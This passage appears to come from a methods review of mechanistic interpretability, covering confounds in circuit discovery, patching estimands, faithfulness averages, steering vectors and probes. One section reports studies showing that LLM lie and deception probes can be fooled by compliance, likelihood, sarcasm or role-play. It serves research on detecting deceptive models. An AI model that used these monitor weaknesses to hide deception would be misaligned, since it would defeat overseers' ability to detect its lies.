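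To find the circuit in the protein model ESM-3, researchers corrupted the other copy of the repeated segment in four ways. They replaced every amino acid with the one that most readily replaces it in evolution, replaced half of them with very dissimilar ones, shuffled the segment, or hid all of it. They also corrupted a control segment at the same distance on the other side of the hidden amino acid. Corrupting the control harmed the predictions much less, so the damage came from losing the repeat rather than from disturbing the protein in general.

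For each corruption, they looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of 85%. Similar substitutions gave the smallest circuit, which contained about 17% of the model's heads and MLP layers for inexact repeats. The other corruptions gave circuits that contained most of this one plus further components. The smallest circuit stayed about as faithful when they tested it with the other corruptions. They conclude that the choice of corruption affects the circuit's size more than the mechanism it reveals.

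The agreement is weaker for individual neurons in the MLP layers. Of the neurons they found with similar substitutions, 83% also turned up when they shuffled the segment. For neurons they had matched to a biological concept, such as a group of similar amino acids, the figure was 73.5%, so about a quarter of the neurons behind the biological part of their explanation depended on the choice of corruption.

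The conflict with Mueller and colleagues is more apparent than real. All four protein corruptions remove the repeat but differ in what else they disturb. Pomerants and colleagues also chose them partly because they damaged the predictions about equally, and left out milder versions that changed only a fifth of the segment. By contrast, moving an answer and relabelling it change different target variables. Zhang and Nanda saw both patterns in the indirect object task. Adding noise to a name or replacing it identified nearly the same heads, while corrupting different names identified mostly different ones.

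Even so, corruptions aimed at the same information don't always identify the same core heads. Zhang and Nanda also tried a task with prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a number above 45. They either changed the 45 to 01 or added noise to it. Changing the number identified five heads, all helpful. Adding noise identified only three of these, along with two other helpful heads and three harmful ones.

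Finding a small, faithful circuit also doesn't prove that the corruption was the best choice, because a circuit has an advantage when researchers test it with the same corruption they used to find it. Mueller and colleagues searched for indirect object circuits in GPT-2 small with mean ablation and with corrupted prompts, then tested both sets with corrupted prompts. Across circuits of many sizes, faithfulness differed from 1 by an average of 0.29 for those found with mean ablation and 0.03 for those found with corrupted prompts. They note that this is expected when the search resembles the test. A later competition on the benchmark also tested every circuit with corrupted prompts (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

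Mueller and colleagues trained a model to solve the indirect object task with a particular circuit, which let them check the methods against a known answer. They measured how often each method ranked a connection in the true circuit above one outside it. Mean ablation did so 78% of the time and corrupted prompts 73%. The large advantage of corrupted prompts disappeared in this test, though it covered only one artificial model.

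## Where have uncontrolled prompt features misled published studies?

Researchers usually discover these problems by retesting a published circuit on prompts that vary something the original prompts kept fixed. If they change only one feature and the result shifts, they have shown that the result depended on that feature. Often, though, a pattern in the failures only suggests which feature is responsible, and someone still has to test it.

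### Repeating both names

Wang and colleagues describe the indirect object circuit as finding the names, discarding any that occur twice, and outputting the one that remains. In their prompts the name that occurs twice is always the giver's, so a model could get the same answers by avoiding the giver. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, separated these two procedures by inserting "Mary was happy" between the clauses of the usual sentence. Both names then occur twice, so discarding repeated names leaves no name to output. GPT-2 small still makes "Mary" about eight times as probable as "John".

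The circuit did better than the full model on such prompts, although a circuit that followed the published procedure should fail on them. Over 200 prompts of each kind, the full model's logit difference was 3.5 on ordinary prompts, 2.1 when Mary's name occurred twice and 1.2 when it occurred three times. The circuit's was 3.1, 2.7 and 3.2. Dividing the circuit's value by the model's, as Wang and colleagues did, gives a faithfulness of 0.90, 1.29 and 2.59.

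Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test a circuit, and called it S2 hacking, after the second occurrence of the subject, John. The test replaces activations along every path outside the circuit with averages. In ordinary prompts only John's name occurs twice, so the circuit includes a path from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from the other words. In the new prompts the second "Mary" should activate those heads too, but the averages overwrite its path. The remaining signal concerns only John, so the circuit suppresses "John" and outputs "Mary". One S-inhibition head, which splits its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model, attends mainly to "John" in the isolated circuit.

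When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the new prompts, they found every head of the original circuit again. The edges overlapped by 92% with two mentions of Mary and 85% with three, and the added edges came from the extra words. So the original search had found heads that GPT-2 small also uses on prompts outside the original format. The published procedure held up less well. Faithfulness also needs care, because checking only whether the circuit still gave the right answer would have missed the problem.

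The new prompts are also longer, so the repeated name may not be the only cause of the full model's lower score. Inserting "Anna was happy" instead would help separate the effect of the repeated name from the effect of length.

### The same heads with different inputs

A head can belong to the circuit on every prompt and still receive different information on different prompts. In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in 3,000 indirect object prompts. They combined 15 wordings with two name orders (the answer first or second in the opening clause) and wrote 100 examples of each combination. This counterbalancing separates the effects of wording from those of name order.

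Their method, ACC++, needs no corrupted prompt. It starts from the components that directly affect the answer's logit. For each attention head among them, it looks for a small set of signals (parts of earlier components' outputs) without which the head's attention to the word it attends to would fall below a threshold. It then repeats this step for the heads that produced the signals. This gives one circuit per prompt, and Franco and colleagues grouped the circuits by how many parts they shared.

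In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups that matched the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, they grouped by wording instead, and even "working at" a place and "commuting to" it gave different groups. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits grouped only weakly by either name order or wording.

Head 9 in layer 9 (9.9), a name mover, appears in GPT-2 small's typical circuit for both orders, but it receives very different signals in each. When the answer comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. An S-inhibition head writes the same mark at the end of the prompt, and head 9.9 attends to the name with the matching mark. When the answer comes first, it can't carry that mark, and the model relies on more general signals about parallel structure. This account is more tentative than the grouping because a language model wrote the descriptions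 of the signals. Only 63% of GPT-2 small's signals passed a statistical test for having a reliable description.

Franco and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that none of the three models has a single circuit for the task. Whether that is right depends on how finely one describes a circuit. The groups were less distinct when the researchers compared only heads or edges, and most distinct when they also compared the signal on each edge. A researcher who patches whole heads might therefore find similar circuits for both orders. The abstract of their ICML conference paper, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, is more measured and describes clusters of prompts with distinct mechanisms. It also reports that models reuse components across languages, although the signals are often specific to one language.

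In GPT-2 small, prompts with only one name order may give a circuit partly specific to that order, while a balanced set averages over two mechanisms.

### Mismatched objects and places

A circuit can have a good average score and still fail badly on some prompts. To find such prompts, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested three already well-known circuits. These were the indirect object circuit; the greater-than circuit, which completes a range of years; and the docstring circuit, which predicts the next function parameter in Python documentation and belongs to a four-layer model.

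They measured failure with the KL divergence, which compares the full model's probability $p(t)$ for each token $t$ with the circuit's probability $q(t)$:

$$D = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The value is 0 when the circuit and the full model give every token the same probability. It becomes large when the circuit gives a low probability to a token that the full model makes likely.

The original studies matched their prompt pairs closely. In the indirect-object task, both prompts in a pair named the same place and object. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso instead paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, even when the places and objects differed. They also ran the test with the original matching.

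| Circuit | Mean divergence, unmatched | Mean divergence, matched | Largest, unmatched | Largest, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 0.59 | 14.64 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 1.38 | 12.07 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 0.08 | 5.31 | 0.60 |

Matching reduced the indirect object circuit's average divergence by almost nine-tenths. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the unmatched test by arguing that the published explanation of the circuit doesn't involve the place or the object, so changing them shouldn't matter. The test is reasonable if the circuit is supposed to reproduce everything the model predicts, but too strict if the circuit is only supposed to choose between two names. In eight of the ten worst unmatched cases, the circuit's top prediction was "them", a natural continuation of a corrupted prompt in which a third person gives something to a couple. The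 logit difference between the two names would not include the logit for "them".

But this can't explain the matched failures. In the ten worst matched cases, the full model always predicted the right name and the circuit always predicted the giver.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that the worst prompts often involved romantic objects. A kiss or a necklace appears in six of the ten worst unmatched cases and seven of the ten worst matched ones. They suggest that some components outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. When they grouped all the prompts by object, these two objects again did especially badly, so the object does seem to matter. Romance as the reason is only a suspicion. The dataset had just eight objects, all four unmatched "kiss" cases use the same sentence about Erica and Justin, and the other four cases involve a basketball.

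The docstring circuit failed more obviously. Seven of its ten worst cases used the same corrupted prompt, which contained the parameters "file", "filename" and "files". In all seven, the circuit's top prediction was "file", which was never the right answer. Words from the corrupted prompt had reached the output through components outside the circuit.

The greater-than circuit held up well. Even in its ten worst unmatched cases, its top prediction was the same as the full model's. Matched pairs give slight evidence that the circuit may leave out a preference for round numbers. For a range that starts in 1520, the full model's top predictions were 30, 25 and 40, whereas the circuit's were 21, 23 and 22, all of which are valid endings.

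There is less evidence on arithmetic. Nainani and colleagues note that earlier researchers tested the greater-than and arithmetic circuits on other prompt formats but made mostly qualitative comparisons. Changing the numbers in a sum can also change the size of the answer and how common its token is, which is a reason to suspect a confound in arithmetic circuits but doesn't demonstrate one.

### Recalling a fact or guessing from a name

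A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have learned where the author was born, or it may only associate a Swedish-sounding name with Sweden. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, argue that well-known studies of factual recall mixed the two. Meng and colleagues had based their conclusion that middle MLP layers recall facts on 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. Saynova and colleagues judged that 510 of these probably relied on shortcuts, such as a name typical of a country or a word shared by the subject and the answer. Another count found 365 facts that the model was unlikely to have memorized, because few people look up their subjects on Wikipedia. (The two groups can overlap, so one can't add them.)

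They then built separate sets of prompts for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. For shortcuts, they used prompts about invented people, since the models can't have memorized anything about them, and kept the answers that a model gave consistently across paraphrases. For exact recall, they required a correct, consistent answer about a well-known subject, with no obvious shortcut. They also collected inconsistent answers, which they treated as guesses, and ordinary Wikipedia sentences whose next word isn't a fact.

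As in the original finding, the middle MLP layers were important for exact recall. For guesses and shortcuts, late MLP layers at the last token mattered more. However, the middle layers were also important for the ordinary sentences, so their importance alone can't show that a model is recalling a fact. A second method, which blocks attention between chosen words, did distinguish exact recall from ordinary text.

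The prompt sets differ in more than the presence of a shortcut, since one contains invented people and another well-known subjects. For GPT-2 XL, the exact-recall set also covers only 191 facts. So the results show that the kind of prompt changes which layers appear important, but not exactly how far shortcuts distorted the original study. (Comparisons between recall and reasoning prompts can have a similar problem if one kind is longer.)

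Future work could build a better contrast pair by replacing "Astrid Lindgren" with an invented Swedish-sounding name, which would remove the memorized fact but keep the shortcut. A component that uses only the shortcut should then have little patching effect.

### The letters on multiple-choice answers

Mueller and colleagues varied an answer's letter and its place in the list separately, but in most multiple-choice questions, the two change together. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) describes a circuit for answering such questions in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. Near the end of the circuit are "correct letter" heads, which attend to the label of the right answer. The information these heads use to choose a label fits into three dimensions, and the researchers wanted to know what it represents.

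They copied the heads' attention from one question to another and measured how much of the model's performance this recovered, then repeated the experiment with altered questions. Removing the introductory sentence or changing the separators between the options made no significant difference. Replacing A, B, C and D with random capital letters made a significant difference, though the patch still recovered a third to a half of the loss. Part of the mechanism therefore carries over to other letters, and part seems specific to ABCD.

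That second part might respond to the particular letters, or it might respond to position in a list but work best on a familiar sequence, since models rarely encounter lists labelled O, E, B and P. The experiment shows that the choice of labels matters, but not why. Testing numbered options did not answer the question, because Chinchilla did badly on them even before any patching, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

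A mismatch between prompts was useful here. The two questions in a pair usually had different lengths, so their labels were at different token positions. If the heads simply attended to a fixed position, such as the 110th token, copying their attention from one question to the other should have failed. It worked well with ordinary labels, which partly rules out that explanation.

### Steering vectors and probes

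Researchers also use contrasting prompts to build steering vectors and probes, which are not circuits. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept, such as anger. A probe may detect a property that the model never uses. Both come from comparing sets of text, so an unwanted difference between the sets can distort them too.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced such a difference in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. For ten concepts, they made one dataset with a natural mix of topics and another of equal size in which about 90% of the examples came from a single topic. A simple steering vector is the average activation for one concept, $\mu_t$, minus the average over all the concepts, $\mu_G$. This vector scored 0.565 with the natural data and 0.306 with the skewed data, on a scale from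 0 to 2 that combines expression of the concept, relevance and fluency. The skewed data had made it mostly a vector for the topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.849 to the topic direction (1 would mean that the two pointed the same way).

Their remedy keeps only part of the vector:

$$v_t = P_t(\mu_t - \mu_G)$$

The projection $P_t$ keeps directions along which activations for the chosen concept spread out more than activations for the other concepts. To find them, Xenos and colleagues compute a matrix $S_c$ that describes the spread for each concept $c$, and take the leading eigenvectors of

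$$A_t = S_t - \frac{r}{|N_t|}\sum_{c \in N_t} S_c$$

Here $N_t$ is the set of other concepts, and $r$ controls how strongly their spread penalizes a direction. Topics vary within every concept, so the subtraction suppresses topic variation. With the skewed data, this method scored 0.543 without using any topic labels, and its similarity to the topic direction was only 0.071. Removing the known topic direction by hand gave a score of 0.583.

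The experiment clearly shows the damage, but the skew was extreme and deliberate, so we can't tell from it how often ordinary datasets have this problem. The remedy also depends on the nuisance feature varying among the other concepts. For example, if formal language varied only within the examples of the chosen concept, the projection could keep it.

### Lie detectors

In many lie-detection datasets, true answers are also the more likely ones and the ones that comply with the model's instructions. A probe could learn any of these properties and still appear to detect lies. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight probes from earlier work, using data that separates these properties.

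Von Klinski and colleagues first had three models answer questions as ordinary assistants and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Most probes distinguished the true answers from the false ones, but they could have done so by detecting the instruction to play a character, which accompanied only the false answers. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same instruction. This matches the instructions but introduces a new imbalance, because the true answer is now unlikely and breaks character.

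Three further tests each put truth in conflict with one other property. In the likelihood test, earlier examples reward wrong answers, which makes another wrong answer more likely. In the persona belief test, the model plays someone who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but is not told to express it. In the compliance test, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the false one, "[11]", follows it.

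The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. The scores (AUROC) are the probability that a probe ranks a true answer above a false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a lower score means the probe tends to rank the false answer higher.

| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same instruction | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
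| The same statements after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Truthful and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, including forced wrong answers (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Compliance caused the most problems. Every earlier probe scored below 0.4 on that test except one, which scored 0.956 but failed completely on persona belief. The training pairs for the probe in the third row shared the same prompt, but this did not balance compliance, and the probe still almost always scored the compliant falsehood higher.

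von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe partly on questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly, which makes the false answer both likely and compliant. Its perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are therefore not surprising. The 0.976 with the same instruction is better evidence, since the training data contained no characters of this kind. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three special tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same instruction.

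Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, tested two earlier deception probes on text that isn't meant to deceive. The probes labelled 87–100% of examples as deceptive when the model was sarcastic, played "wrong answers only" or recited a line as an actor. Recital is an especially good control because it reuses the words of an earlier lie, such as "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week", and changes only the situation. However, the words alone don't seem to explain the result, since translating or paraphrasing the lies gave rates below 36%.

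These tests show that the probes don't isolate an intention to deceive. The probes could instead be using role-play, false statements or a general association with deception, and the tests don't settle which. A sarcastic answer contains a false statement, so a probe for falsehood would be right to flag it. The results also differed between the probes. When the model played a medieval peasant, one probe labelled 96% of the answers as deceptive and the other 4%. Gupta and colleagues recommend matching the two sides of a contrast dataset on topic, length, tone and style, and adding honest examples that resemble the deceptive ones.

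### High accuracy without the concept

Like high faithfulness, high accuracy on new examples doesn't rule out a confound. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed this in *Probing the Probes* with ResNet50, an image classifier. For example, they trained a probe to detect horses and collected images without horses that it mistook for images of horses. They then trained a second probe to separate these mistakes from other images without horses, so none of its training images contained a horse.

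Across 148 concepts, such probes detected the missing concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two kinds of probe also learned similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear together.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues infer that ordinary probes rely heavily on correlated features, such as an object's surroundings. The accuracy figures show that a probe can do well without any examples of its concept. The similarity between the two probes is harder to interpret, because the first probe selected the images used to train the second. That selection would make the probes somewhat similar even if the first had mostly learned what a horse looks like.

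### Demonstrated and suspected confounds

The last four rows of the table concern steering vectors and probes. "Demonstrated" means that researchers varied the feature and the result changed.

| Feature | Study | Symptom | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition of the answer's name | Nainani and colleagues | The circuit outperforms the full model | Search again on prompts that repeat both names | Demonstrated, though prompt length also changed |
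| Order of the names | Franco and colleagues | One head receives different signals | Trace each order separately | Demonstrated with ACC++, not with patching |
| Place and object in the corrupted prompt | uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso | Mean divergence of 5.15 instead of 0.59 | Match the place and object | Demonstrated |
| Romantic context | uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso | Severe failures with "kiss" and "necklace" | Test many more objects | Suspected |
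| Shortcuts based on names | Saynova and colleagues | Late layers matter more than middle ones | Separate recall from guessing | Suspected in the original data |
| Answer letters | *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* | Patching recovers less with random letters | Vary the labels and their places separately | Demonstrated, but the reason is uncertain |
| Topic | Xenos and colleagues | Steering score falls from 0.565 to 0.306 | Balance the topics or project them out | Demonstrated with a planted skew |
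| Likelihood, persona belief and compliance | von Klinski and colleagues | Some probes prefer false answers | Train on data that separates them from truth | Demonstrated |
| Role-play or false statements | Gupta and colleagues | Probes label sarcasm and recital as deception | Add honest examples that resemble lies | Failure demonstrated, feature suspected |
| Surroundings of an object | Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues | 74% accuracy without examples of the concept | Check what the probe responds to as well as its accuracy | Suspected in ordinary probes |

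## Which average does a set of pairs estimate?

Suppose a researcher patches a component on two templates and finds an effect of 0.9 on template 1 and 0.2 on template 2. If 70% of the pairs use template 1, the average effect is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. If only 30% use it, the average is 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, the component belongs to the circuit in the first case but not the second, although the model is the same. Both averages are correct, but for different populations of prompts.

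A study's estimand is the exact quantity it is meant to estimate. In a circuit study, the estimand depends on which prompts the researcher averages over, how much weight each one gets, and whether the researcher patches the clean run or the corrupted one.

### Four averages

*Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (Stuart, 2010) distinguishes the average effect of a treatment on everyone from its average effect on the people who received it. *Introducing the CP-plot for Causal Inference with Observational Studies* (Tian, Yang and Ding, 2026) also defines the average effect on those who did not receive it. Suppose surgery adds an average of six years of life for the patients who have it and would add two for those who don't. If a quarter of patients have surgery, the average over everyone is 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3 years. The three averages differ because doctors tend to operate on the patients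 who benefit most.

A fourth average covers only the patients whom researchers could match. If they drop treated patients who have no close counterpart, the result applies to the remaining sample. Greifer warns in *Estimating Effects After Matching* that this sample may not correspond to any particular population. Li (2011) writes in *Propensity Score Analysis with Matching Weights* that it also depends on the matching algorithm and on how close a match must be. Li instead keeps everyone and weights patients by $\min(e, 1-e)$, where $e$ is a patient's probability of treatment. A patient with a 50% chance of surgery counts 25 times as much as one with a 2% chance.

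Li's weights define a clear population, but that population can differ a lot from the full one. In a simulation in *Overlap, matching, or entropy weights* (2022), 17% of people received the treatment. The average effect over everyone was closer to the effect on the untreated, while Li's average was closer to the effect on the treated. When 83% received the treatment, the opposite was true.

We can apply these averages to prompts by taking the component's clean activation as the treatment, though this is a proposal, not an established convention.

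| Average over | Medical study | Patching study |
|---|---|---|
| The treated | Patients who had surgery | Clean prompts, with corrupted activations patched in (noising) |
| The untreated | Patients who did not | Corrupted prompts, with clean activations patched in (denoising) |
| Everyone | Both groups | Both kinds of prompt |
| The matched | Patients with a close counterpart | Prompts for which the researcher could write a suitable partner |

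A researcher can run the same prompt with either activation, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient's outcome both with and without surgery. The first two averages are therefore simple to compute for the prompts at hand, but determining which other prompts they apply to is harder.

### Clean prompts or corrupted prompts?

The AND and OR gates described earlier show how far the first two averages can differ. Let the output be 1 if the gate works and 0 if it doesn't. Noising one input to the AND gate then has an effect of 1, and denoising it has an effect of 0. For the OR gate, the effects are 0 and 1, respectively.

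Noising therefore measures how much a component matters when everything else is intact, and denoising measures how much it matters when everything else is corrupted. The average over both kinds of prompt is 0.5 whether a component needs both inputs or either one, so reporting the two effects separately is better.

The same choice arises in tests of a whole circuit. Miller and colleagues list four such tests. In a clean run, a researcher can corrupt the circuit and expect the behaviour to disappear, or corrupt everything else and expect it to remain. In a corrupted run, the researcher can restore the circuit and expect the behaviour to return, or restore everything else and expect it to stay absent.

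Two of these tests should produce the right answer, but the second is stricter. The first restores the circuit in a corrupted run, where clean information can also flow through edges outside the circuit. The second prevents this by corrupting every edge outside the circuit in a clean run. A circuit with missing edges could therefore pass the first test and fail the second.

The estimand also depends on the replacement value. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program that computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One edge carries only the position of each token, which is the same on every prompt, so copying the edge's activation from another prompt preserves the information, while zeroing it destroys the information. Earlier researchers counted this edge as part of the correct circuit but searched for circuits by copying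 activations, so their search methods appeared to miss it. When Miller and colleagues also used copied activations to define the correct circuit, all three search methods recovered that circuit perfectly.

### How filters change the population

Researchers usually filter their prompts before averaging. They keep names that are a single token, so that one logit represents the answer, and pairs whose prompts have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other. They also often keep only prompts that the model answers correctly.

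Let $\tau$ be a component's effect on a given kind of prompt, $e$ the chance that a prompt of that kind passes the filter, and $p$ the share of all prompts that pass. Tian and colleagues give a formula for the gap between the effect on the treated and the effect on everyone. The algebra works for any selection, so one can use it for filters:

$$\tau_{\text{kept}} - \tau_{\text{all}} = \frac{\text{cov}(\tau, e)}{p}$$

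Suppose the researcher writes equal numbers of prompts from the two templates above, so the average effect is 0.55. A filter that keeps 70% of template 1 prompts and 30% of template 2 prompts keeps half the prompts overall, and the covariance between pass rate and effect is 0.07. The filter raises the average by 0.07 / 0.5 = 0.14, to 0.69. A filter whose pass rate is unrelated to the effect leaves the average unchanged, however many prompts it removes.

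Whether the model answers a prompt correctly is especially likely to be related to the effect being measured. Components' contributions to the logit difference roughly add up, so the model is more likely to answer correctly when a helpful head contributes a lot. Averaging over only the correctly answered prompts will therefore tend to overestimate that head's average effect over all prompts.

Dropping the prompts a model gets wrong can also change the mix of templates. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets 98.8% of ordinary indirect object prompts right when the answer comes first, but 60.8% when the sentence names three people. If a researcher wrote equal numbers of each and dropped the ones the model got wrong, the ordinary prompts would make up 62% of the remaining set.

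Stuart's rule for medical studies is that outcomes should play no part in matching, because researchers could otherwise select a sample that gives the result they want. Filtering by correctness breaks this rule only partly, because it uses the model's answer before any patching, not the patching effects. It is also reasonable because there may be no behaviour to explain on prompts the model gets wrong. But the resulting circuit describes how the model answers the prompts it gets right, and researchers should report this.

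The other filters also narrow the population. Tokenizers tend to give single tokens to frequent words, so requiring single-token names favours common names. When Rai and colleagues required single-token numbers, they could study arithmetic in only one of their three models, because the other two split most two- and three-digit numbers into several tokens.

Stuart recommends defining exclusions by one or two variables where possible, which makes the results easier to interpret. Limiting names to one token follows this advice, but keeping only the prompts the model got right does not, so a paper that uses the second filter should report how many prompts it removed from each template.

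A researcher can also correct for a change in the mix of templates by estimating the effect in each template, then averaging the estimates using the intended template weights. Stuart describes the same step for groups of similar patients. Weighting each group by its number of treated patients gives the average effect over the treated, and weighting it by its total size gives the average effect over everyone. Reweighting can't recover prompts that the filter removed completely, or correct for selection within a template.

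### When the average hides a split

A component with an effect of 0.4 on every prompt has the same average as one with an effect of 0.8 on half the prompts and none on the rest. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note, describes a real case involving a feature from a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many simpler signals. The feature seemed quite important across all indirect object prompts, but its activations showed that it took part only when the giver's name came first. This fits Franco and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 small's circuits group by name order.

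The note's second example is about steering vectors. As the researchers increased the steering strength, the average response changed smoothly in the intended direction, but steering had the opposite effect on a significant fraction of individual examples.

The note recommends reporting the variance along with the mean. But high variance doesn't reveal its cause, and a researcher who tries many ways of splitting the prompts will eventually find one that seems to explain it. The note compares this to p-hacking, which is running many analyses until one gives a significant result.

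### Faithfulness is also an average

The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the indirect object circuit is a ratio of two averages over all prompts. One could instead calculate the ratio for each prompt and average the ratios.

Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 4 and 0.25. The ratio of the averages is 4.25 / 5 = 0.85, while the average of the ratios is (1 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.625. The ratio of the averages gives the first prompt four times as much weight as the second, because the full model's logit difference is four times as large there.

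When Miller and colleagues did both calculations on the indirect object circuit in 2024, the average of the ratios was substantially higher than the ratio of the averages. So the circuit must have recovered a larger share of the logit difference on prompts where the full model's difference was small. For example, if the circuit's differences were 3 and 1.5 instead, the ratio of the averages would be 0.9 and the average of the ratios would be 1.125.

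Averaging the ratios isn't necessarily better. If the full model's difference on one prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the ratio is 10,000%, and that prompt can dominate the average. Miller and colleagues found several prompts with ratios in the tens of thousands of percent.

Miller and colleagues also scored the two name orders separately. The circuit's faithfulness was consistently higher on prompts with the giver's name first than on those with the answer first. Scores varied widely even among prompts with the same order, and they conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. A circuit can get a good average if scores far above 100% offset scores below zero, so they recommend reporting the worst cases too.

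The score also depends on other details of the test. It rose as Miller and colleagues averaged over more prompts to produce the replacement activations. The median score was well over 100% when they replaced activations edge by edge at the token positions the circuit specifies, the version they consider closest to the published circuit. The 87% is therefore hard to read as a property of the circuit alone.

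Subtracting a baseline, as in the faithfulness formula given earlier, doesn't solve the problem of small denominators. Of the 817 scores Rai and colleagues calculated with that formula, 125 fell outside the range from 0 to 1, with extremes of −0.85 and 2.49. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for one circuit. Such a circuit produces a much larger logit difference than the full model, so it is not a more faithful copy than one that scores 1.

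### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues tested what happens when a dataset mixes prompts that a model handles in different ways. They used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and four tasks:

- indirect object identification
- addition
- completing a repeated sequence of names
- entity binding, in which the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to name the object in one of them

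For each pair of tasks that a model could do, they searched for one circuit on each task alone and another on 600 prompts split evenly between the two. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges. These are the results for addition and entity binding in Llama:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
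| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit almost completely fails on the other task's prompts, while the mixed circuit does well on both. The mixed circuit mostly combines the other two. Of its edges, 28% appear in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores could easily mistake it for a single mechanism.

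With EAP-IG, the more accurate gradient approximation, every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both tasks across all ten combinations of model and task pair. With plain edge attribution patching, the pattern appeared in seven of nine cases. In one exception, the two separate circuits already worked partly on each other's tasks. In the other, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. Mixing therefore doesn't always produce a circuit that works for both tasks, but a high faithfulness score can't rule out mixing.

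The mixture can be uneven. Rai and colleagues mixed indirect object prompts with sequence completion prompts in GPT-2 small and varied the share of each. With 30% indirect object prompts, the mixed circuit's faithfulness on the indirect object task was 88% of the dedicated circuit's, and at 40% the two were about equal.

### Variants of the same task

Few researchers would mix addition with entity binding by accident, but many combine templates of one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of the four tasks, each with 600 prompts for finding a circuit and 200 for testing it. The variants in a pair differed in one respect, such as name order, the number of items or the kind of label. For variants $i$ and $j$, with circuits $C_i$ and $C_j$ and test prompts $D_j$, they calculated the shortfall

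$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

where $f$ is faithfulness. This compares the circuit from variant $i$ with the one found specifically for variant $j$, on the same prompts. To see how much faithfulness varies by chance, they resampled each variant's test prompts twice, scored the same circuit on both samples, and repeated this 2,000 times. The noise floor is the difference that 95% of these repetitions stayed below. They counted a transfer as a failure if the shortfall exceeded the larger of the two variants' noise floors.

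| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs, or 32%, transferred both ways. This figure also depends on the mix of tasks, because 101 of the pairs come from entity binding. If each task had equal weight, the figure would be about half.

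The seven complete failures are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. Three came from replacing names with labels such as "Person X", which caused a failure in every model. A fourth occurred in Llama, in the transfer between prompts with three people and prompts with an extra sentence. The other three involved entity binding questions about the eighth item in a list. Some of these failures were small. One transfer fell short by 5.9 percentage points, against a noise floor of 5.3.

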